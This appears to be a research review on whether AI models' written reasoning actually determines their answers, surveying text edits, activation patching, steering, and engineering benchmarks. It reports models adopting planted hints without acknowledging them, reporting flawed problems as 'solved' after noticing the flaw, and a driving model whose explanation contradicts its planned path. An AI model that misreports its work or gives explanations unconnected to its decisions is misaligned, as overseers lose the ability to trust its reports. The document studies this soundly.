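| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 78.7% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 88.7% | 11.1% | 43% |

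On medical questions, deleting a sentence from Claude Opus 4.6-R's reasoning changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. On GSM8K, doing the same to six models with at most 8 billion parameters changed the answer 55% of the time on average. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models' reasoning is decorative, because the models have learned to reach the answer without it.

The models whose answers changed most were also wrong most often. They may depend on their steps because they can't solve the problems otherwise, or their answers may be unstable and change after almost any disturbance. Shuffling the sentences changed 90.8% of Nemotron-Ultra's answers, which is consistent with both explanations. The paper reports no reruns with unedited steps, so readers can't work out how much of the high figures is due to the edits rather than random variation. The low figures are more reliable,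 because random variation can hardly be large when fewer than 5% of answers changed.

Basu and Chakraborty consider the objection that a model might have several valid routes to the answer, so losing one sentence doesn't matter. They reply that a model which recovers the answer from any single sentence cannot be combining information across sentences. This reply is not convincing, because the model presumably still has the question, and a model that solves 95% of such problems could work out the answer from that alone. They needed a baseline in which the model gets the question with no sentences. They concede that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be upper bounds.

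### When the result of an edit misleads

A model whose working has been edited to read M = 60 kN·m may recalculate wL²/8, get 45 and still choose the IPE 240. The answer hasn't changed, but the model clearly read the edited line and may well have used the original one. An evaluator can read the continuation and count separately the cases where the model follows the edit, corrects it openly or corrects it silently. RFEval's formula is harsher, since it counts a model as unfaithful for failing the condition about influence even when the model openly rejects the planted flaw and returns to its original answer. An engineer would usually call such an open correction good practice. A silent correction is more worrying, because anyone who reuses the trace will copy the wrong number.

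Another way to prevent the model from repairing an edit is to change a value that it can't recalculate from the brief. A beam problem that gives only a load and a span may have no such value. In a larger task, an evaluator could change a stress returned by a finite element program, if the model can't run the program again.

Redundant steps can hide a step's influence on the answer. Suppose the trace also contains the line "stress in the IPE 240 = 139 MPa, acceptable". An evaluator who deletes the moment but keeps this line leaves the answer in the trace. Cutting off the trace after the edit removes later copies, but not earlier ones. The evaluator can instead run four versions of the trace: one with neither step altered, two with a single step altered, and one with both altered. If the answer changes only in the last version, the model used at least one of the two steps, and altering either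 alone would not have revealed this. The number of combinations grows quickly in a long trace, so finding a minimal set of steps is a separate task.

An edit can also be so unnatural that the model ignores it, or changes its answer for the wrong reason. Zhao and colleagues' main example of a decorative step is a line that checks a trigonometric identity. Their random offsets turned sine squared into sine to the power of −1, among other changes, and the model's confidence barely moved. The model may never have used the check, as they say, or it may have ignored the line because the edits made it nonsense.

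Edits should therefore look like something the model could have written, and the evaluator should also make harmless edits of the same kind. In the beam example, rewriting 45 kN·m as 45,000 N·m or changing it to 47 kN·m should not change the chosen section, and the share of answers that change anyway should be counted in the noise rate. Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of their planted mistakes were plausible. Han and colleagues screened theirs with a second language model, discarded 1,313 of 8,499, and had people review a sample of 70.

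Every moment from 37.8 to 48.6 kN·m leads to the IPE 240. The offsets of up to 3 that Zhao and colleagues use would change 45 to a value between 42 and 48, so even a model that relied entirely on the moment line would never change its section. This problem matters less in competition mathematics, where a small change in one number usually changes the final answer. For the beam, the edit has to be large enough to cross a boundary between sizes, or the model has to report the required modulus along with the section. Measuring the model's confidence instead of its answer helps a little, but a model that sizes the beam correctly should be almost as confident at 47 kN·m as at 45.

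Closed models are the hardest to test, whether or not the provider hides the trace. Han and colleagues explain that these models often have safeguards, such as digital signatures on the reasoning, that make it hard to alter. They tried pasting the flawed argument into the conversation instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had said. Testers can delete sentences from any model's visible response, but if the model also produces hidden reasoning, that reasoning could still determine the answer.

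The evaluator can then switch off the private reasoning, where the provider allows it, or change the brief and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues inserted a suggested answer into the prompt. The models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. For the beam, the brief could mention that a colleague chose the IPE 270. If the answer changed from IPE 240 to IPE 270, the evaluator would know that something outside the calculation had influenced it, but not which of the written steps mattered. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

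Models sometimes answer without writing any steps. GPT-OSS-120B produced two or more sentences of reasoning for only 38% of Basu and Chakraborty's medical questions and often replied with just a letter. Its result for that task does not cover the remaining questions, which may be the easiest for it.

### Replacing the model's internal activations

All these tests change the text, whereas activation patching changes the network's internal numbers, called activations. Suppose an engineer runs an open model on two traces that are identical except for the moment, which is 45 kN·m in one and 60 kN·m in the other. Software saves the activations at the position of the number 60. It then reruns the 45 trace but, at one layer, overwrites the activations at the position of the number 45 with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards the IPE 270, the moment affects the answer through the activations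 at that layer and position.

One way to express the result is

share transferred = (p_patched − p₄₅) / (p₆₀ − p₄₅),

where p is the probability that the model names the IPE 270. If that probability is 0.02 with the 45 trace, 0.90 with the 60 trace and 0.68 after patching, the share is 0.66/0.88, or 75%. The engineer can repeat this for other layers, and also for the load and the span in the brief. A large effect from the span and almost none from the moment line would suggest that the model sizes the beam directly from the brief.

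A text edit can't separate those routes as cleanly, because the model can compare the edited line with the brief and reject it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about hidden shortcuts, such as a memorised pattern that replaces part of the calculation. The trace may look entirely consistent, and they say that only methods with access to the model's internals can detect the shortcut.

Zhao and colleagues used steering, a method closely related to patching, on mathematics problems. They averaged the activations at sentences with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9 and subtracted the average at sentences with a score of 0. They then added this difference to the activations at a sentence they wanted the model to use, rather than replacing those activations with ones from another run, as patching does. Subtracting the difference should make the model disregard the sentence.

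The researchers first took sentences with planted errors that the model had ignored, and steered the model towards using them. This succeeded if a correct answer became wrong. They then took planted errors that had misled the model, and steered it away from them. This succeeded if the model recovered the correct answer. The table shows how often each worked on the MATH problems, with a random change of the same size for comparison. The researchers had calculated the steering direction on a different set of problems.

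| Model | Made to use the error | Random change | Made to disregard the error | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron (1.5B) | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

For Qwen-2.5, this is good evidence that whether the model uses a written step depends on something measurable inside it. The evidence is weak for Llama-3.1, because a random change worked nearly as well at making the model disregard an error. All the figures come from whichever layer gave the best result, which inflates both columns. Any wrong answer also counted as a success, even if it was not the one the planted error implied, so some successes may have occurred simply because the change disrupted the calculation.

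A related experiment used cases in which the models wrote a correct check of their own work but based their answers on earlier numbers that the researchers had altered. Steering the models towards the check recovered the correct answer in at most about 51% of these cases.

Basu and Chakraborty examined the internal states of two small models without altering them. In Qwen3-0.6B, the correct answer to a mathematics problem was among the ten most likely tokens by layer 4 of 28, but deleting a sentence from the reasoning trace still changed the answer 55% of the time. A model can apparently have the answer available early and still depend on the text, so finding the answer inside the network is not enough to show that the trace is post-hoc.

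Patching and steering both require the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network. The software has to run the network, stop at a chosen layer and overwrite the activations there, whereas a commercial interface typically returns only text and sometimes token probabilities. Han and colleagues note that these methods are also specific to a model's architecture, so a result for one open model can't be assumed to hold for the closed model that a design office has bought. Zhao and colleagues list GPT-OSS-120B among their open-weight models, although Basu and Chakraborty mistakenly describe it, like the rest of their ten main models, as available only through commercial interfaces. A team could therefore delete sentences from the model's traces and patch its activations on the same problems.

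## Engineering studies that compare the reasoning with the decision

Engineering researchers have also compared what models write with what they decide, though not always by editing the reasoning. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether models claim to have solved mechanics problems that have no solution. *CircuChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) looks for circuit solutions that break the sign rules stated in the brief. *EEE-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) puts false captions next to electrical diagrams. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the decision in a driving model's reasoning and measures whether the planned path gets worse.

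| Study | Problems | What the researchers changed | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang | Mechanics | A fact in the brief, and later the status options | Observed mismatch |
| Ravishankara | Direct-current circuits | Component values and source directions | Observed mismatch |
| Li and colleagues | Questions with diagrams | A caption placed before the question | Intervention on the input |
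| Song and colleagues | Driving | The decision in the reasoning, and the inputs | Intervention on the reasoning |

### An impossible problem reported as solved

Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version of each pair is valid, and the other changes a single value or assumption so that the situation it describes cannot exist. The pairs come from five families, with six pairs in each:

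- A two-span beam carries more than the load at which it would collapse.
- A gauge reading contradicts the way a beam lifts off its bed.
- A curved strip that is supposed to snap from one shape to another is too shallow to do so.
- A turbine disk spins faster than the speed at which it would burst.
- A disk shrunk onto a shaft is supposedly still tight after a spin test that has loosened it.

Two independent numerical methods solved each problem and had to agree to one part in a million on every numerical answer. OpenSees, an earthquake engineering program, also passed 62 checks on three of the families, and these checks covered every planted flaw in those families.

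Fourteen models worked through the problems without tools in late September 2026. The prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed. They had to end each reply with a machine-readable answer containing the requested numbers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer.

One of the flawed problems concerns a steel beam 7.8 m long, lying on a bed that can push up on it but cannot hold it down. It carries 130 kN at 3.7 m from its left end and 510 kN at 6.2 m. The brief asks which ends lift off and by how much, and what length of the beam stays in contact, among other things. A reader can check by hand which end should lift. The combined load acts at

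(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640 = 5.69 m

from the left end, or 1.79 m to the right of the middle. If the beam were rigid, its left end would lift once that distance exceeded a sixth of its length, which is 1.3 m. The full calculation, which allows for bending, shows that the left 2.15 m of the beam comes off the bed and that its end rises 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at that end confirms the rise of 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, the gauge reads 2.84 mm downwards, and everything else is the same.

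Yang and Wang print extracts from four replies to the flawed version:

- GPT-6 Astra calculated the uplift, pointed out that the gauge contradicted it, and reported "cannot solve" without giving any numbers.
- Fable 5.1 pointed out the same contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, gave the right numbers for a lifted beam, and reported "solved".
- Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, gave numbers for a beam in full contact, and reported "solved".
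- Haiku 4.5 used the 2.84 mm in its calculation without questioning it, and reported "solved".

An engineer who read Fable 5.1's whole reply would learn that something was wrong with the gauge reading or the brief, but software that read only the status would record the problem as solved and pass on the numbers.

Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 then answered a corrected problem. Eight of the 11 disregarded a gauge reading. In two others, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest load the beam could carry, and in the last, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight disk as loose. Six of the 11 replies mentioned the correction in the structured answer, and the other five only in the prose.

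In these 11 replies, the numbers agree with the written reasoning, but the status does not. "Solved" may have meant that the model had given the best available answer. A sensible engineer might also set aside a gauge reading that contradicts the mechanics, but would be expected to report it.

The twelfth reply is more worrying because Opus 5 noted that the load was beyond collapse but used it in the calculation anyway. It got a residual moment of 126.0 kN·m, which corresponds to no possible state of the beam. An older model, Opus 4.8, did this more often. It stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 missed rejections and still gave numbers in 5 of those. Stating the flaw probably had little influence on the numbers in these replies, but this is an inference from reading them, because Yang and Wang never edited the reasoning to see whether the numbers changed.

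The seven models that solved at least 22 of a separate set of 25 valid problems missed 13 flawed problems in 210. Three of those models account for 12 of the misses, in 90 problems. The other four missed one in 120, so 12 in 90 is not a failure rate for leading models in general.

The labels also need some caution, partly because no human expert checked them. Two language models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged whether each reply stated the flaw, and GPT-6 Astra settled their disagreements. All three were among the models under test, though they were not shown which model had written each reply. The two raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.89 over 232 missed rejections), but Yang and Wang chose the final categories after seeing where the raters disagreed. The finding that 11 replies answered a corrected problem is more reliable, because the returned numbers match the solution of that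 problem.

### Solving valid problems and rejecting flawed ones

The table compares nine of the models on the 25 valid problems and the 30 flawed ones. The last column shows how many flawed problems a model failed to reject even though it stated the flaw.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Misses that stated the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | No misses |
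| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 7 of 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 3 of 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 8 of 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 0 of 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 2 of 27 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 rejected 28 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 only 7. A design office that looked only at the valid problems would still choose Opus 4.8, which solved 76% of them to GPT-5.5's 64%. Even that lead is doubtful, because three of GPT-5.5's nine failures were stalled connections. Excluding those three, GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 22 (73%).

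Lack of skill in mechanics doesn't explain Opus 4.8's low rejection score. The model solved the valid version in 25 of the 30 pairs but rejected the flawed version in only 5 of those. GPT-5.5 solved 18 and rejected the flawed version in 16.

Opus 4.8 could also find errors when asked to. Yang and Wang gave the models 21 worked solutions to standard problems, each with one wrong step, and Opus 4.8 located the wrong step in all of them. It rejected only 6 of 20 standard problems with a flawed premise when the prompt gave no warning, but 17 of the same 20 when the prompt told it to check for flaws and offered "flawed" as a status.

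The three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, noticed the flaw but still reported "solved" in a much smaller share of their misses on these standard problems than on the harder ones. Together they missed 23 of their 60 flawed standard problems, and stated the flaw in only 11 of those 23 replies.

A rejection isn't always evidence that the model checked the problem, either. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid versions, and every time its only reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

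### What the status options change

About a day after the first runs, Yang and Wang retested four of the models with two versions of the prompt. In one, the model could answer "solved" or "cannot solve", as before. In the other, it could answer "solved" or "flawed", and was asked to give the type of defect and a reason. Neither version included an instruction to look for flaws.

| Model | Options offered | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
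|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | "cannot solve" | 12 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 12 |
| Opus 5 | "flawed" | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | "cannot solve" | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | "flawed" | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | "cannot solve" | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | "flawed" | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | "cannot solve" | 0 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | "flawed" | 15 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 7 |

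Sonnet 5's numbers are smaller because a usage limit stopped its run early, and six of its 16 replies to flawed problems under the original options are missing.

The new options helped three of the models a great deal, but Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all solved fewer valid problems. Rejections of valid problems explain only part of this drop, because they rose from none to two for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 but fell from one to none for Sonnet 5.5.

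This intervention targeted the reporting format, not the reasoning. The mechanics of a beam don't depend on the wording of a status field, so a decision that changes with the wording wasn't based on the mechanics alone. The new options may have given the models a better way to report a flaw they had already noticed, or prompted them to look for one. The second explanation seems likely for Opus 4.8, which hadn't mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses but rejected every flawed problem when given the new options.

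The retest also showed how unstable these counts can be. In three earlier runs with the original options, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems. In the retest, with the same options, it rejected 12. Its score on the valid problems barely changed. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether the model varies this much between runs. The raters did not label the new replies, so we don't know whether Opus 5 stated the flaw in its 18 new misses.

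### Right magnitude, wrong sign

In circuit analysis, the sign of a current depends on which direction the engineer chooses as positive. Suppose a 10 V source drives a current anticlockwise through a 5 Ω resistor in a single loop. The current is 2 A, but if the brief defines clockwise as positive, the correct answer is −2 A. A model that answers 2 A has the physics right but has not followed the sign convention. EngTrace's final-answer check ignores signs, so it would accept this answer.

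Ravishankara built a benchmark to separate these two kinds of failure. It has 50 problems on five types of circuit, and each model must solve every problem by two prescribed methods, which makes 100 tasks. The prompt states the conventions, including that currents in a loop are clockwise unless otherwise stated. A circuit simulator and a separate Python program had to give the same result for every reference value. A model passes a task only if all the requested values, typically three currents and two voltages, are correct.

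When a model failed, GPT-5 read the model's derivation alongside the correct values and assigned the failure one cause. Getting the right magnitude with the wrong sign, or using the wrong method, counted as a compliance error. Wrong equations, wrong arithmetic and invented values counted as competence errors.

| Model | Correct | Compliance errors | Competence errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
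| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65 | 7 | 28 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 31 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 1 | 96 |

An outcome check would rate GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 equally, although an engineer would have to correct quite different mistakes in their work. The benchmark usefully shows how to learn more from a failed answer than a score of zero provides.

Ravishankara also argues that more capable models follow instructions less well, because habits from training override the stated convention. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have few compliance errors partly because a sign error counts as a compliance error only if the magnitude is right, and their magnitudes seldom were. GPT-5 also judged its own failures and found no competence errors among them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged a sample of 50 failures from all the models and agreed with GPT-5 on the broad category in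 80% of them (a kappa of 0.57).

The benchmark includes a test of this argument, but the results are inconclusive. About half of the tasks are "traps", in which the source directions or component values make the correct answer look unusual, such as a negative clockwise current. If habit were overriding the convention, models should fail more often on traps. GPT-5 scored lower on traps than on the other tasks (62.5% against 69.2%), but Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher (68.8% against 61.5%). With about 50 tasks in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Ravishankara does not report compliance errors separately for traps.

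GPT-5's errors were also concentrated in certain circuits. It solved all 20 tasks on ladder circuits but only 6 of 20 on a simple network with two loops and opposing sources. It had no competence errors, so the other 14 must all have been compliance errors. The same general conventions applied to both types of circuit, so a general disregard for them doesn't explain the difference. The wording of the two-loop problems may have left a direction unclear. The simulator and the Python program would not have revealed this if both were based on the same reading of the problem.

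The study found a mismatch between the brief and the answer, which is different from a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. GPT-5 read derivations only for the failed tasks, and nobody edited them, so the results don't show whether the models' written equations produced their answers.

### A caption that contradicts the diagram

A model can also go wrong by relying on a problem's text and neglecting its diagram. Li and colleagues collected 2,860 electrical and electronics engineering questions that come with circuit diagrams, waveforms or other figures. In 2024 they tested 17 models, all now well out of date. The best, GPT-4o, answered 46.78% correctly, compared with 17.45% for random guessing.

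To test whether the models were using the figures, the researchers placed a caption before each question. Some captions were accurate descriptions written by GPT-4o. In others, GPT-4 had changed a detail, for example from "increasing" to "decreasing". The researchers still instructed the models in the prompt to answer from the figure.

| Model | No caption | Honest caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|
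| GPT-4o | 46.78% | 45.35% | 38.99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.99% | Not reported | 35.21% |

GPT-4o lost 7.8 percentage points with the false captions and 1.4 with the honest ones, so the false details probably account for about 6.4 points of the drop. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "laziness". The effect varied widely and inconsistently between subjects. On questions about electrical machines, GPT-4o lost 13.7 points but Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 1.2.

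In one example, the figure shows a signal that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. Without a caption, GPT-4o chose the right formula. When a caption wrongly described a fall from 1 to 0, GPT-4o wrote that the function starts at 1 and decreases, and it chose a matching formula. The written reasoning was wrong but may well have been faithful, and a reader who compared it with the figure would find the mistake immediately.

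The experiment changed the input but didn't edit the reasoning, so it shows that the caption influenced some answers but doesn't show whether the written steps did. The scores also don't show how many of the new wrong answers matched what the false captions implied and how many came from general confusion.

### Replacing the decision in a driving model's reasoning

Some driving models take camera images and text, write a few lines of reasoning, and then plan a path for the car. Developers hope the reasoning will explain the path. *Reasoning4Sciences* describes this as a trend across the sciences and says a major advantage of reasoning models is that their decisions are easier to audit. But auditing the reasoning is useful only if the path depends on it, which Song and colleagues tested.

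The researchers assembled about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving logs. Each example has images from the car's cameras, text giving the car's current motion, recent positions and route, a written explanation, and the path the human driver took. The explanation describes the scene, analyses it and ends with an overall driving decision. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write the explanation and then the path.

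For the intervention, the researchers replaced the decision in the model's explanation with an incompatible one from a different scene, then let the model go on to plan the path. They gave the paths an open-loop and a closed-loop score, both over three seconds. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans. Replacing the decision lowered the average open-loop score from 92.56 to 92.39 and the average closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17.

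If the model had followed the replacements, for example by planning a turn on a straight road, the scores should have fallen much further. So the decision line had very little effect on the path. However, the researchers left the description and analysis of the scene unedited, and those parts may still have pointed to the original decision. They also report average scores, not how many paths changed or followed the replacement.

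They partly addressed this by training more versions of the model with some of the information removed. "Text data" in the table means the car's motion, recent positions and route.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and text data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Text data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
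| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Learning to write the explanation made almost no difference to the planning scores, and a model without the images planned about as well as one with them. The result without images is alarming for a driving model, but it also reflects a weakness in the test. A car's path over the next three seconds depends largely on how it is already moving, so a model can score well by continuing that motion. The slightly lower collision rate with reasoning may be a small benefit or just noise.

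Reinforcement learning did not connect the reasoning to the path either. Song and colleagues trained the full model further, rewarding accurate paths and the required format, and its scores fell slightly, to 92.25 and 91.74.

The training examples may be part of the reason. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations after seeing the path the human driver had taken, so every explanation was post-hoc. The model could learn separately to write convincing explanations and to predict the path from the text data, because nothing in the examples required the path to depend on the explanation.

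The researchers also altered the text data while leaving the images unchanged. In one test they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction too. In every case they inspected from the model with the extra training, the explanation still matched the images, for example by giving reasons for a left turn, while the planned path went the other way. This is the clearest mismatch between reasoning and decision in the four studies. A passenger who read the explanation would expect the car to turn in the opposite direction from the one it had planned.

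In another test they added a small false sideways velocity to the text data. They divided the resulting change in the path's endpoint by the change that would follow if the car simply kept that extra velocity:

relative response = change in endpoint / (sideways velocity × time).

For a car travelling at 10 m/s, a false sideways velocity of 10% of its speed is 1 m/s, which would move the endpoint of its path by 3 m over three seconds. A relative response of 1 means that the endpoint moved by exactly that much. The relative response averaged 1.00 over 300 scenes when the false velocity was 2% of the car's speed, and 2.17 when it was 10%. GPT-4o, which had no special training for driving, had a relative response of 1.35 at 10%.

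Song and colleagues argue that a model that based its path on the images and its own reasoning would hardly react to such errors. That seems too strict, because a good driver also uses the speedometer, and a relative response of 1 may mean only that the model relied on the reading. A response above 2 is harder to justify.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. While the model was writing the path, the text data received 27% of the attention in the final layer, the written reasoning 19% and the images 2%. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because the reasoning received more attention than the text data in the early and middle layers, and because a passage can receive attention without changing the output.

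Together, the edited decisions, the retrained models and the altered inputs are strong evidence that these driving planners did not need their written reasoning. But the planners are mostly small models, their task has a very short horizon, and the text data nearly determines the answer. A model that plans a long assembly sequence for a robot, writes hardware code or schedules a power grid may depend more on its intermediate steps, and the driving results don't show whether it does.

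## Testing whether every step was needed

The driving planners did about as well without any written reasoning as with it. A model may need only some of the steps in an engineering trace. Researchers look for the unneeded ones by deleting steps until the answer changes. They have mostly done this on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, so their figures are only a rough guide to engineering calculations.

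### Sufficient sets and minimal sets

An evaluator can show the model the problem and only some of the steps in a trace, then ask for an answer. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, call those steps sufficient if the model gives the same answer as it does with the full trace. Steps that preserve a wrong answer are therefore sufficient too. Their stricter definition also requires the model's probabilities for the possible answers to stay close to those it gives with the full trace.

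A sufficient set of steps is irreducible if deleting any single step changes the answer, and it is a minimal core if no smaller set is sufficient. Every minimal core is irreducible, but an irreducible set can have more steps than a minimal core. A trace can have several minimal cores.

The usual way to find an irreducible set is repeated deletion:

1. Start with the full trace.
2. Delete each remaining step in turn, ask the model for an answer, and put the step back.
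3. Among the deletions that left the answer unchanged, make permanent the one that did the least harm, for example to the model's confidence.
4. Repeat until every deletion changes the answer.

For a trace of 11 steps, this takes at most 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 trials. Finding a minimal core by trying every subset would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 trials. For 30 steps, this takes at most 465 trials, while trying every subset would take about a billion. Each trial may also need several runs if the model's answers vary.

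### Why the order of deletion matters

Chowdhury and Manocha warn that redundant lines can hide each other's influence. If a beam trace includes two calculations of the moment, one using wL²/8 and one using the forces on half the beam, a test that deletes one line at a time and then restores it would mark both as unnecessary, even if the model needs one of them. Repeated deletion avoids this mistake because once one line is permanently removed, the other becomes necessary.

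The order can still affect how many lines survive. Suppose the trace contains these three lines, and the model can do arithmetic but doesn't know any beam formulas:

- Each support carries R = 30 kN.
- The moment at midspan is M = 3R − 45, in kN·m.
- M = wL²/8 = 45 kN·m.

If the evaluator deletes the wL²/8 line first, the other two lines still give 3 × 30 − 45 = 45 kN·m, and both are now needed. If the evaluator deletes the support reaction first, the 3R − 45 line becomes useless and can also be deleted, leaving only wL²/8. Both results are irreducible, but the first is twice as long as the second.

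Deleting lines one at a time can also miss unnecessary lines that cancel each other out. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example from logic in which no single part can be removed but a pair can. The equivalent for the beam would be a trace that doubles the load "to be safe" and later halves the moment to compensate. Deleting either line alone changes the beam size, but deleting both does not.

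Hadad and colleagues studied parts of neural networks rather than text, but their results apply to any test of this kind. If adding parts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, a single pass through the parts finds a sufficient set from which no group of parts can be removed. That would take just 11 trials for the 11-step trace. But written reasoning often breaks this condition, because adding one misleading line to a good derivation can change the answer.

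Where the condition does hold, the evaluator can find the minimal core in fewer trials than trying every subset would take. The evaluator looks for small groups of steps whose deletion destroys the answer, then finds the smallest set that contains at least one step from every group. In the three-line example, deleting wL²/8 together with either of the other lines destroys the answer. The smallest set with a step in both groups is wL²/8 alone, which is the correct core. Testing all groups of up to three steps in an 11-step trace takes 11 + 55 + 165 = 231 trials, plus one to confirm that the proposed core is sufficient.

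### Where the criteria came from

Similar criteria appeared earlier in circuit analysis, in which researchers look for the part of a neural network that performs a particular task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, picks the right name to end a sentence. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink, for example, the model should name Mary. The researchers identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words, and replaced the output of the other heads with average values. They then applied three criteria:

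- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole network. Theirs reached 87% of the network's score.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything the network uses for the task, so the two should still perform alike after researchers disable the same parts in both.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. For every part, there must be some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter.

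Faithfulness in this sense is close to what Chowdhury and Manocha call sufficiency. It differs from the faithfulness of a written explanation.

The circuit criteria treat redundancy differently from the deletion algorithm. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. The deletion algorithm would remove one of them. Under the circuit criteria, one circuit alone is faithful, but only the two together are complete. The pair also counts as minimal, because every part of one circuit matters when the other is disabled.

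Similarly, when researchers disabled the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their circuit included these backup heads but still failed the hardest completeness tests, in which they searched for the parts whose removal would make the circuit and the network differ most.

Applying the criteria to text changes what they measure. Parts outside a circuit can't help once researchers have disabled them, but deleting a line of text leaves the whole network and the brief in place, so the model may recalculate the missing value. Sufficiency therefore shows what a model can do with the remaining lines, not which lines it used when it first answered. Chowdhury and Manocha accept this and say they are measuring behaviour, not the model's internal computation. If the model gives the same answer with no steps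 at all, the minimal core is empty, which could easily happen with a beam problem as standard as this one.

### How much researchers could delete

Chowdhury and Manocha ran the deletion algorithm on traces from four models and six sets of questions. These are some of their results:

| Model | Questions | Steps before | Steps after | Same answer as with the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 9.8 | 3.8 | 96% |
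| GPT-5 | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 11.4 | 6.0 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 8.9 | 4.4 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME24 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 77% |
| Average of all models | All six sets | 9.9 | 5.3 | 86% |

On average, the algorithm could remove nearly half of the steps. The last column compares the model's answer only with its own earlier one, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Every value in it should be 100%, because the algorithm keeps a deletion only if the answer stays the same. Chowdhury and Manocha don't explain why the values are lower. Answers that vary from run to run may account for some of the loss, but the 14% average is large enough to make the "after" figures look somewhat optimistic.

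The comparison with random deletion is more convincing. When the researchers removed half of the steps at random, the model kept its answer in 47% of cases, compared with 79% when the algorithm chose which steps to remove. They could remove 34% of the steps from harder problems and 58% from easy ones. They could remove 51% when each sentence counted as a step, but only 33% when each paragraph did, so percentages from studies that divide the text differently are not comparable.

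In one of their examples, the problem is to find a² + b², given that a + b = 10 and ab = 21. The trace derives 58 from the expansion of (a + b)², then solves for the two numbers, 3 and 7, and confirms that 9 + 49 = 58. The algorithm kept three of the six steps and deleted the confirmation. GPT-5 presumably needs none of the steps to solve this problem, so even three seems like more than necessary.

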